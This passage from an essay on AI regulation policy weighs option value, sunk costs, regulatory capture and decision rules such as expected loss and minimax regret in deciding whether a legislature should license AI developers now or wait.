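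A legislature could accept some risk of capture in a licensing scheme that set minimum safeguards, had its own testing staff and required publication. If the scheme also set a maximum, the legislature would have to count the risk that companies would permanently block stronger safeguards as a reason against acting now, as well as a reason against waiting.

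## Valuing the chance to decide later

A legislature that waited three years before deciding whether to license AI developers would have better evidence. *Option value* is the value of being able to decide later with better information, provided the choice is still available then. Economists have known how to calculate it since the 1970s, and people on both sides of the AI rules debate can appeal to it.

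### Why a reversible choice is worth more than it seems

The calculation comes from two articles about protecting nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a government should allow the development of a natural area whose future value nobody knows. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that keeps a forest this year can still build the road next year, but it can't bring back the old forest after building the road. If the government will soon learn what the forest is worth, keeping it has an advantage that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Henry showed that a government relying on that comparison will make irreversible decisions too often, even if it isn't averse to risk.

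Delay gains nothing unless someone will find out more about what the forest is worth, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose, using invented figures, that adopting the AI licence costs $60 billion, all of it a *sunk cost*, meaning that nobody can recover it if the legislature reverses the decision. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is, the licence prevents $30 billion of harm in the next three years and $130 billion after that. If it isn't, the licence prevents nothing. The legislature will know in three years whether the danger is real.

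- **Adopt now:** 50% × $160 billion − $60 billion = $20 billion.
- **Wait, and adopt only if the danger is real:** 50% × ($130 billion − $60 billion) = $35 billion.

Adopting the licence now has an expected net benefit of $20 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth $15 billion more. Waiting has a 50% chance of saving the $60 billion cost of an unnecessary licence, which is worth $30 billion on average. It also has a 50% chance of allowing $30 billion of harm that the licence would have prevented, at an average cost of $15 billion.

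Economists use "option value" for two different amounts, as *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains. The first, which comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry and is known as quasi-option value, is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. A legislature that waited three years and learned nothing could still adopt the licence, for an expected $5 billion. Learning raises that to $35 billion, so the quasi-option value is $30 billion. The second, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck took from finance, is the value of being able to postpone the decision, compared with having to decide now or never. In the example, that is $15 billion. An advocate of waiting could quote either figure, but the quasi-option value makes the case look twice as strong.

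There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up the chance to learn more before deciding was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

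### One argument for both sides

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses option value to argue against rushing to pass AI laws. In business, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option because they can act now or "hold their authority in reserve". The full value of a new regulation should therefore include its effect on their freedom to choose later. He denies that waiting would leave AI ungoverned, citing more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, along with powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

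Rinehart's argument works best for an agency that already has the power it might need. A regulator that can recall dangerous products will probably still have that power in three years. But Congress has not given any agency the power to license AI models. Supporters who wait to create a licence would need to win votes for it later, and votes available now may not be available then. Rinehart also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, which is reassuring only if somebody can stop the danger after detecting it.

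Arrow and Fisher's argument supports restricting an activity while people learn about it. A supporter of early safeguards can use it in the same way by treating a missed safeguard as irreversible and a licence as something a legislature can still undo.

The correct use depends on what the legislature could actually undo. Suppose the licence has no sunk cost but costs $10 billion to run in the first three years and $50 billion afterwards, and these costs stop if the legislature repeals it. The harms and probabilities are the same as before.

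| Cost of the licence | Can the legislature still adopt it in three years? | Expected value of adopting now | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion, sunk | Yes | $20 billion | $35 billion |
| $60 billion, sunk | No | $20 billion | $0 |
| $10 billion, then $50 billion, ending on repeal | Yes | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| $10 billion, then $50 billion, ending on repeal | No | $45 billion | $0 |

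Rinehart's argument fits the top row, and the argument for early safeguards fits the bottom one. In the third row, the legislature can reverse either choice, so it has to compare only the costs and benefits over the next three years. The licence is expected to prevent $15 billion of harm in that time and costs $10 billion, so adopting it now is slightly better.

Capture moves the licence towards the top half of the table. Repealing a captured licence might end its costs, but at a reform rate of about 1% a year, repeal would probably not come for decades. A licence that the largest developers disliked would be easier to undo. The option to repeal is therefore worth least for captured rules, the kind of early rule that critics fear most.

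Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A government that has done nothing has only the option to delay, since the other three require an existing rule.

### Pindyck's model of two opposing irreversibilities

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) includes both kinds of irreversibility in one model. A pollutant builds up in the environment and breaks down slowly. The government can end emissions at any time, but doing so incurs a sunk cost, which gives it a reason to wait. Any pollution it fails to prevent will remain for years, which gives it a reason to act early. Pindyck calls this second effect a "sunk benefit" of acting.

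The government knows how much harm each ton does today, but not how much it will do in the future. The harm per ton changes at random from year to year, and its *volatility* is the typical size of those changes in percentage terms. The harm may also have a *drift*, or average rate of growth. The government must find the level of harm at which it should stop waiting.

Without uncertainty, it should act when the value of the harm prevented equals the cost of the policy. With uncertainty, Pindyck found that it should wait until the harm is *g*/(*g* − 1) times as high. The number *g* is the positive root of a quadratic equation:

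½σ²*g*(*g* − 1) + α*g* − *r* = 0

Here σ is the volatility, α the drift and *r* the discount rate, or how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. With no drift, *g* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²). If the discount rate is 4% and the volatility is 20%, 2*r*/σ² is 2, so *g* is ½ + 1½ = 2 and the threshold doubles. At a volatility of 40%, *g* falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times its original level.

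In Pindyck's numerical example, emissions are 300,000 tons a year, 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year, and ending emissions costs $2 billion.

| Volatility | Yearly harm per ton that justifies acting | Multiple of the threshold without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $16 | 1 |
| 20% | $32 | 2 |
| 40% | $59.71 | 3.7 |
| 60% | $101.47 | 6.3 |
| 80% | $158.38 | 9.9 |

Suppose the harm is now $20 per ton. If the government ended emissions immediately, it would prevent harm worth $2.5 billion in today's money at a cost of $2 billion, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. But with a volatility of 20%, the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion. Acting now would give up that option, so the government should wait until the harm reaches $32 per ton.

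Greater volatility makes both large falls and large rises in the harm more likely, and waiting becomes more valuable because the government can respond differently to each. If the harm falls, the government has saved $2 billion on a policy it didn't need. If the harm rises, the government can still act, and the only loss is the damage the pollution did in the meantime.

The permanence of damage has a weaker effect. If the pollutant never broke down, the threshold at 20% volatility would fall from $32 to about $21, but it would still be twice the threshold without uncertainty. The effect is weaker because a year of inaction adds only one year's emissions, whereas adopting the policy commits the government to the whole sunk cost. Pindyck found that the same multiple applies when a government can cut emissions in small steps, because the cost of each step is sunk too.

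Nobody knows the volatility of harm from AI, so there is no reason to think that the right multiple for an AI licence is 2. The model also makes assumptions that favour waiting. It treats all the costs of the policy as sunk, which Pindyck himself says may be extreme. It assumes that harm changes smoothly, so the government can watch it approach the threshold and act as soon as it gets there. But AI might cause a sudden disaster, and a licence takes months or years to pass and put into effect.

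Pindyck also assumes that the option to act never expires, but his equations can be adapted to include that risk. Suppose the government has the same chance each year of permanently losing the power to end emissions. The only change to the equation for *g* is to add this yearly risk to the discount rate. Earlier estimates put the chance of reaching the blocking point during a three-year wait at 1% to 10%. With risks of that size and a volatility of 20%, the threshold would fall from $32 to between about $31 and $27. Waiting would still have considerable value. However, this model assumes that the chance of losing the option doesn't depend on how dangerous the pollution proves to be, whereas AI companies might be most able to block a licence when their models are most dangerous.

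### Whether the cost of acting or the lasting damage matters more

The economist Charles Kolstad studied the same conflict in a model with a few periods. As Pindyck describes the 1992 version, the pollutant is permanent and the government learns more about its harm between the first and second periods. If policy has no sunk cost, faster learning means the government should allow less pollution at first, as Arrow and Fisher would predict. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can justify either more or less pollution at first.

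Kolstad later simulated the greenhouse effect to see which irreversibility mattered more. *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology* (Dijkstra and van Soest, 2003) reports that he found the irreversibility of the damage made no difference, which suggests that only the sunk cost of reducing emissions should affect the timing. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but a government that has allowed too much pollution can usually make up for it by cutting emissions more sharply later. Past emissions restrict its choices only if it would want to remove gas that is already there.

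A blocked AI safeguard would be a different kind of loss, because the government could no longer correct its mistake later. In Kolstad's and Pindyck's models, pollution harms people but never weakens the government's power to reduce it. Their finding that sunk costs can dominate is therefore good evidence about ordinary harms that accumulate while a legislature waits, but much weaker evidence about the risk of losing the power to act later.

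Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, study a case closer to the AI problem. They also note that sunk costs often have a larger effect than lasting damage, then re-examine this when the system could cross a tipping point at an unknown time and trigger irreversible damage. In one version, the system tips when damage reaches a critical level, and in another, a random event tips it. They suggest that people's beliefs about how irreversible the damage is may help explain why environmental disputes last so long.

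Companies may become able to block safeguards because the industry reaches a certain size or because of a random event. If size is the cause, each year in which legislators can still defeat the companies shows that the critical size is larger than the present one. If the cause is a random event, such as an emergency that an official uses to govern without the legislature, past safety is less informative.

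In an earlier abstract for the same research, which used the Asian carp invasion of Lake Michigan as its example, Sims listed "political inflexibility" beside sunk costs as a reason policies are hard to reverse. A government that expects to be stuck with a rule should want stronger evidence before adopting it, which fits Dickinson and Frazier's argument about sticky statutes. But rejections also persist in American politics. Inflexibility therefore lowers the value of waiting too, because a legislature that rarely returns to a question may never use its legal power to decide later.

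Greater uncertainty can be a reason to act sooner. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found that a government should cut emissions immediately if it is uncertain enough about how much of the pollutant will build up. In their model, harm rises faster than the amount of pollution, so a small chance of a very large build-up adds a lot to the expected harm. Pindyck's basic model has no such effect, because volatility in it makes the future harder to predict but no worse on average. Knowing very little about AI could therefore be a reason to wait or to act, depending on whether the uncertainty includes a significant chance of extreme harm.

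### Models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have recently applied similar reasoning to AI, mostly by asking how quickly society should adopt it. In these models, "delay" means using AI later, which would usually require a government to regulate early. So an argument for slow adoption is closer to an argument for the licence than for waiting three years to pass it.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. One of their examples is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because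 a more capable system does more harm when misused.

Society learns about the danger over time, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will happen. Suppose they initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, a disaster occurs at a rate of 10% a year. After three years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 16%, and after ten years to about 8%.

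A sector should adopt AI when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. The sectors where AI could do the least damage should go first, and the rest should follow slowly until society is fairly sure that the technology is safe. Private companies would adopt it too quickly, because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may help if a government can't set a different tax for each sector.

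They also found that faster technological progress can be a reason for slower adoption when damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. Faster progress makes a disaster worse. It also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so society loses relatively little by starting a few years later. Even in this case, faster progress can speed up adoption at first, because the new technology becomes better than the old one sooner.

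Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches different conclusions from Acemoglu and Lensman by changing the assumption about how society learns of harms. He calls their version "lab learning" because researchers could discover the harm without anyone using the technology. In his version, people discover harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

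His model has two periods. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and causes damage of 3 in each period if AI is harmful. If society had no prospect of learning whether AI is harmful, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below one in three. If the chance is 40%, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, society stops using it. There is a 60% chance that it isn't, in which case society gains 1 in the second period. If the two periods count equally, the total expected gain is 0.4, so society should adopt AI despite expecting to lose at first. This remains true up to a 50% chance of harm.

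If society can't reverse adoption, it has to keep living with any harm it discovers. At a 30% chance of harm, it would have adopted AI fully without the prospect of learning, but with that prospect it does best to adopt a little under 60% at first. At 35%, it would otherwise have avoided AI altogether, but now it should adopt a little under half in order to learn. At 40%, it should not adopt at all. (These figures follow from Gans's payoff equations, as some of the solved formulas in the January 2024 draft appear to contain algebra mistakes.)

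| How society learns about harm | If it can reverse adoption | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists make no change |

The table shows how a society that can learn differs from one that can't. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

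People can learn about AI's harms from laboratory tests and from use. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, and nobody should want to learn that from use. Gans points out that laboratory tests are less good at showing how people will change their behaviour in response to a technology, such as how students will study once they all have AI. A licence that requires tests before release makes sense for harms that tests can detect, but for harms that depend on how people change their behaviour, it might prevent the use that would provide the evidence.

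*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) describes an option between full release and no release, in which a developer first gives a model to a limited number of users. A test with more users is more likely to produce information. The regulator should allow full release immediately when the potential harm to society is small, but require a limited test when the harm is more uncertain, and then approve or withdraw the model.

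Guerreiro and his co-authors considered taxing developers for the harm they cause instead. But a developer who is too optimistic about safety expects to pay little tax and releases too much. The regulator could correct for this if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Limits on testing and release avoid the problem because they don't depend on what the developer believes.

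The regulator needs its powers before the first test. A government that waits for evidence before creating them can't order the trials that might provide it, or order a withdrawal if the trials go badly. OpenAI's limited release in June 2026 needed no licensing statute, but it depended on the company's agreement. The model also assumes that withdrawing an AI system ends its harm. That is plausible for a system that runs on the developer's own computers, but much less so for one that anyone can download and copy.

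### When waiting is not an option

The regulators in these models never lose their power to act. Acemoglu and Lensman allow the technology to get stuck in some sectors, but the government can still tax or ban it elsewhere. Gans explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power. Callander's is the only model in which the ability to reverse adoption declines as the industry grows. In all of them, waiting has option value only if whoever waits can still act on what they learn.

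Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal made a similar point about business strategy in 2004. According to Tewari's summary in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), they argued that a series of decisions is a real option only if it comes with a credible right to act, a limited downside and a meaningful choice later on. For example, a company that buys the right to purchase a factory next year has an enforceable contract and can lose no more than it paid for it.

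Postponing an AI licence preserves a useful option if the legislature can still pass it later, the harm from waiting is limited, and the evidence improves. All three conditions might fail. The legislature has the legal right to act later but may not have the votes. The harm AI does during the delay has no fixed limit. Companies that control the evidence may prefer that it doesn't improve. These conditions are a matter of degree, though, so a legislature with a 90% chance of being able to pass the licence later still keeps most of the option's value.

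In the first example, waiting was worth $15 billion more than acting. Suppose the licence could become impossible to pass, but only if the danger is real, since the most dangerous AI may also give its owners the most power. If this happened, the legislature would lose $70 billion, which is the $130 billion of later harm minus the $60 billion cost of the licence. It should still wait unless the chance of this happening is above 21%, and the earlier range of 1% to 10% is well below that.

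Suppose the later harm would be $1 trillion instead of $130 billion. Waiting still saves the same amount if the licence turns out to be unnecessary, so its advantage is still $15 billion if the legislature is sure it can act later. But a blocked licence would now cost $940 billion, and a 1.6% chance of that is enough to make acting immediately the better choice. Greater danger raises the cost of losing the option without raising the benefit of waiting, which can't exceed the cost of the mistaken rule it might avoid.

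A captured licence could cost far more than $60 billion, particularly if it blocked stronger safeguards, and a higher cost would make waiting more attractive again. The comparison therefore depends on the size of the possible harm and the chance that the legislature could still prevent it after waiting. People disagree widely about each.

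## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are disputed

A legislature that can't settle these disagreements still has to decide whether to pass the licence. Antitrust lawyers have spent forty years on the similar problem of how courts should treat a business practice when they can't tell whether it harms anyone. They compare *error costs*, the loss from a mistaken decision multiplied by the chance of making it. They disagree mainly about which mistakes correct themselves.

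### Whether markets correct mistakes faster than courts do

In *The Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1984) argued that courts should lean towards permitting what they do not understand, because the harm from wrongly permitting a monopoly shrinks over time as its high prices attract competitors. But if a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, later courts follow the precedent, so other companies have to give the practice up as well and the benefits "may be lost for good".

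He also described how a mistaken prohibition persists. Companies that would lose business to the forbidden practice want the prohibition to stay. A company sued for using the practice usually denies having used it instead of explaining why it is useful, so judges rarely hear the argument that might change their minds. AI licensing could have a similar effect. If developers stop building a kind of model because the regulator always refuses to license it, nobody collects the evidence that such models are safe.

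Easterbrook accepted a flat ban on plain price-fixing, because it is almost always harmful, and he admitted that competition might take a long time to erode a monopoly. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, which applies his reasoning to digital markets, stresses that he thought competition would limit, but not eliminate, the harm from wrongly permitting a practice.

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, replied that monopolies last longer than Easterbrook's followers assume and bad rulings don't last as long. He cites a study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted more than eight years on average, even though the authorities broke up 80% of them. Kodak, Xerox and General Motors dominated their markets for decades. A dominant company can also shut out the competitors who are supposed to end its dominance,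 as Microsoft did with rival browsers.

By comparison, the Supreme Court took seven years to abandon one bad antitrust precedent and ten years to overrule another. In the meantime, lower courts can read a bad precedent narrowly, and Congress can override it. By one count, Congress overrode 275 Supreme Court decisions on all subjects between 1967 and 2011. However, Baker's two precedents have the same weakness as the four AI rules examined earlier, because they are all cases in which the rule did change. A 1911 ruling against manufacturers who set retail prices lasted until 2007, although the Court narrowed it after eight years and lawyers still dispute whether it was a mistake.

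Hovenkamp (2022) goes further in *Antitrust Error Costs*, arguing that economists were already abandoning the models of near-perfect competition behind Easterbrook's view by the 1980s, and that the bias against enforcement survives mainly because companies that profit from it keep promoting it. If he is right, companies have captured a rule for deciding cases, which is worth more to them than any single regulation. Their motive doesn't make the argument for the rule wrong, but a legislature should ask who gains from a presumption, as it would with a bill.

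### How far the argument applies to AI

Easterbrook's reasoning applies well to AI harms that competition can reduce, such as high prices or poor service, but not to a model that helps someone release a pathogen. Competition can't repair that damage, and may make it more likely by pressuring developers to release models before their rivals do.

The assumption that wrongly permitting something is a self-correcting mistake is weakest when the means of correction could be lost. If AI-empowered actors become able to block correction while the legislature waits, wrongly permitting their conduct becomes the lasting mistake. Easterbrook's principle that courts should worry most about errors that do not correct themselves would then favour acting early.

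A captured licence is a worse case than the ones Easterbrook had in mind, because the mistaken rule persists and also keeps out the newcomers whose competition might have reduced the incumbents' power. Statutes may also be more durable than precedents. At the middle estimate, a captured rule has a 1% chance of ending each year, so it has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, which is how long the Supreme Court took to overrule the slower of Baker's two precedents. A duty to report incidents keeps out hardly anyone, so Easterbrook's argument has much less force against it.

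Baker also points out that if companies could be sued for harmful uses of a practice throughout the period studied, finding that it rarely did harm doesn't show what would happen without that threat. Similarly, three years with little harm from AI would be weaker evidence that developers need no licence if they had been careful because they expected a licensing requirement.

### How strong the evidence of harm should be

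Antitrust lawyers argue about a general presumption, whereas *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) shows how to calculate the right standard of evidence for a particular decision about AI. It uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding when noisy evidence is strong enough to act on.

Suppose a regulator has a test that gives each AI model a danger score. Harmful models score higher on average, but some safe models also score high and some harmful ones score low. The regulator has to pick a cutoff and stop every model that scores above it. A lower cutoff catches more harmful models and stops more safe ones. The best cutoff is the score *x* at which:

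*f*(*x* | harmful) / *f*(*x* | safe) = [P(safe) × cost of wrongly stopping] / [P(harmful) × cost of wrongly allowing]

The left side is how much more likely a harmful model is to get that score than a safe one. The right side is the ratio of the expected extra losses from the two errors, each compared with the correct decision.

If the ratio is extremely small, the cutoff is so low that almost any score would lead the regulator to stop the model. The regulator then has no reason to wait for the result, and Kaivanto calls this a red light. If the ratio is extremely large, almost any score would lead the regulator to allow the model, which is a green light. In between, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor, which is an amber light.

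For example, suppose that wrongly stopping a model does 10 units of harm and wrongly allowing it does 500. The test is weak, with the average scores of safe and harmful models one standard deviation apart. Suppose also that the regulator doesn't wait for the test result if even a safe model would have less than a 0.4% chance of passing. Under Kaivanto's formula, the regulator should then stop the model without waiting if the chance that it is harmful is above about 32%. With a better test, which separates the averages by two standard deviations, the threshold rises to about 97%.

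Better tests therefore make it worth waiting for evidence even about a model that is probably dangerous, but only if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. That condition holds for a model the developer has not yet released, but not for a three-year delay in passing the licence, during which developers would go on releasing models. An amber light also requires somebody with the power to turn it red, and no regulator yet has that power by statute. Kaivanto's model therefore supports a licence with good tests more than it supports postponing the licence.

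If a test is worthless, the decision depends only on the prior probabilities and how bad each mistake would be. Kaivanto points out that the same happens when the public stops trusting the scientists. Each side then follows its own view of how bad the mistakes would be, and society polarises even if nobody holds an extreme position.

Some people hold positions that no calculation can reconcile. Kaivanto quotes a version of the precautionary principle that would forbid a risky activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, takes nearly the opposite view, that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Each position in effect treats one kind of error as infinitely bad. Milder versions of the two positions are compatible. The Rio Declaration of 1992 requires only that governments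 not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, and a government can follow it while counting the benefits it would lose by stopping an innovation.

The model works best for a specific use of AI, such as a medical device, which a regulator can try out with a limited number of patients. Kaivanto doubts that it works for general-purpose AI models, which are the ones the licence would cover, because nobody can credibly list the losses that a mistake about them would cause. His formula still helps locate the disagreement, since two people who reach different answers must differ about the losses, the probabilities or the quality of the test.

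### How often precaution was a mistake

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency, describes a check of this claim. Hansen and his co-authors collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or overregulation. They accepted a case as a false positive only if a government had regulated and later science gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent.

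Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a blight to return.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- American regulators were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food.

The researchers found that the danger was real in about a third of the 88 cases. Acid rain, for instance, had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. They judged the science still unsettled in another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones. Most of the remaining cases were alarms that had never led to regulation, or complaints that considered only one of several risks.

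Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had counted highly uncertain risks as real. He wrote that they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. By these standards, a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

Cox's objection is a good reason not to treat 4 out of 88 as a measurement. Even without it, the figure would not show how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because the researchers started from a list of complaints rather than a list of such rules. The study does show that many well-known examples of overregulation are weaker than the people who repeat them suggest.

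A false positive can also be a good decision. When the government began the swine flu programme, twelve soldiers at one army base had fallen ill with a virus resembling the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. The programme had a budget of $135 million, and the pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth the money at any chance of a pandemic above about 3.5%. At a 5% chance, 19 out of 20 such programmes would turn out to be unnecessary, and the government would still be right to start them. (This leaves out the deaths that the vaccination programme caused, which would raise the threshold, and the 33,000 deaths in 1968, which would lower it much more.)

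None of this is evidence about captured rules, because Hansen and his co-authors asked whether the danger existed, not whether the rule did more good than harm or whom it served. An AI licence that addressed a real danger would count as a justified precaution under their method, even if companies had captured it and made the tests meaningless.

### Three decision rules compared

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI licence causes a loss of 10 if the country turns out not to need it, and that lacking a safeguard it does need causes a loss of 500. A correct decision causes no loss. Assume for now that the licence works and that a legislature that waits will not get another chance.

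Someone who minimises *expected loss* multiplies each loss by its probability. If *p* is the chance that the harm is real, adopting the licence has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*) and waiting has an expected loss of 500 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10/510, so under this rule the legislature should adopt the licence if the chance of harm is above about 2%.

*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and it requires no probabilities. The regret of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best decision would have. A legislature's regret is at most 10 if it adopts the licence but could reach 500 if it waits, so under this rule it should adopt the licence however unlikely the harm is.

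A precautionary rule for catastrophes also ignores probabilities, but it compares options by their worst outcomes instead of by regret. Its simplest form, maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

| Decision rule | What it compares | Adopt now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, 1% chance of harm | Average loss | 9.9 | 5 | Wait |
| Expected loss, 10% chance of harm | Average loss | 9 | 50 | Adopt |
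| Minimax regret | Largest possible regret | 10 | 500 | Adopt at any probability |
| Precaution against catastrophe | Worst possible loss | 10 | 500 | Adopt at any probability, if a loss of 500 counts as a catastrophe |

Under the expected-loss rule, a dispute about probabilities affects the decision only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of 2%. A sceptic who puts the chance of harm at 3% and a pessimist who puts it at 60% should both vote for the licence. If the sceptic's estimate were 0.5%, they should vote differently.

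The threshold would also be harder to reach if the legislature could sometimes still adopt the safeguard after waiting. If there is a 20% chance that the harm is real and a 5% chance that the legislature loses its power to act while it waits, the chance of needing a safeguard and never getting it is only 1%. The legislature should then wait, if we ignore the harm done in the meantime.

Minimax regret and maximin agree in the table, but they can differ when an innovation might bring large gains. Suppose banning a kind of model leaves everything as it is, while allowing it brings a gain of 800 if it is safe and a loss of 500 if it isn't. Maximin favours the ban, because a loss of 500 is worse than no change. Minimax regret favours allowing the model, because missing a gain of 800 is a larger regret than taking a loss of 500.

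### What a rule for catastrophes adds

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. Under the first, regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, which is the reasoning behind option value. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

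In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends the second principle partly because people often underestimate how much a catastrophe adds to the expected loss. Politicians also delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits come in the distant future. Both are reasons to apply the expected-loss rule properly. Someone who enters a loss of 500 when the true loss is 50,000 will set the threshold at 2% instead of 0.02%, and correcting the estimate fixes that without a new decision rule.

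His remaining argument does go beyond expected loss, because it relies on the difference between risk, where people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. If nobody can say whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% or 10%, an expected loss calculated from it is meaningless, and looking at the worst case may be the only option left. Some people think advanced AI is like this. But a legislature rarely knows so little. It may not know the chance that companies will be able to block a licence within three years, but it can give reasons to think 5% is more plausible than 90%.

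Sunstein has also set limits on worst-case reasoning. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which names AI as a possible application, warns that eliminating the worst case creates serious problems if doing so is very costly, gives up large benefits or "miracles", or brings uncertain risks of its own. An AI licence could have all three drawbacks, because it might be expensive, it might delay a medical discovery, and companies might capture it.

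"Irreversible" also has several meanings. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. A patient who dies while a useful AI system awaits approval is lost as permanently as one whom a faulty system kills. Sunstein distinguishes two meanings that are more useful. The first concerns keeping choices open, and the second concerns losses that are different in kind, such as the extinction of a species. A missed AI safeguard might be irreversible in either sense, but only the first concerns whether people could still correct the mistake.

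### When either side can imagine a disaster

Minimax regret and maximin depend heavily on which possibilities people include. In the table, an adopted licence is assumed to work. Suppose companies could also capture the licence and use it to block a real safeguard that the legislature would have passed in time if it had waited. Adopting the licence could then cost 510, which is 500 for the missing safeguard plus 10 for the useless rule. The largest regret from waiting is still 500. Minimax regret now favours waiting, even if this kind of capture is a thousand times less likely than the harm from delay.

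Supporters of a licence could cite a still larger disaster, such as human extinction, and opponents could cite a ban that denies every future generation the benefits of AI. A rule that ignores probabilities therefore favours whichever side imagines the larger loss. Minimising expected loss has a milder form of the same problem, because a loss a million times larger can offset a probability a million times smaller.

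The worry about permanent stagnation has some basis. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett distinguished moratoriums that soon ended, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, from those that became indefinite bans. He saw a considerable chance that society would effectively ban AI development indefinitely, and he thought this would probably do more harm than good. But he was writing about long pauses, and he accepted that many other forms of AI regulation may be desirable. His argument would count against the licence only if the regulator might refuse every advanced model for decades.

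Nuclear power is a common example of how that might happen. Hansen and Tickner discuss the claim that precaution after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stopped construction of new American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. They reply that the industry was already in trouble. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors, mostly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The stagnation lasted for decades, but it is doubtful that regulation was the main cause.

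Holding both sides to the same standard is the best protection against imagined disasters. Anyone who claims that a loss would be permanent should explain what would stop people from reversing it. A national ban on advanced AI might last for decades, since laws tend to persist, but voters and legislators could still lift it, which makes it easier to reverse than the loss of working elections and courts. A worldwide ban might be harder to lift, because enforcing it might require an authority powerful enough to inspect every large data centre, and such an authority might be difficult to remove.

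For the licence, minimising expected loss over a range of probabilities seems better than either of the other rules, because people must state how likely they think each disaster is. If the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, worst-case reasoning can still justify a light precaution, such as a duty to report incidents, but it is a poor basis for a burdensome measure that could itself go badly wrong.

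### Whether the costs of delay multiply

Research on complex systems gives a reason to think that delay is usually the worse error. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that when a risk spreads quickly through connected systems, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the harm from early action is often "linear and additive". They compare AI failures to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it.

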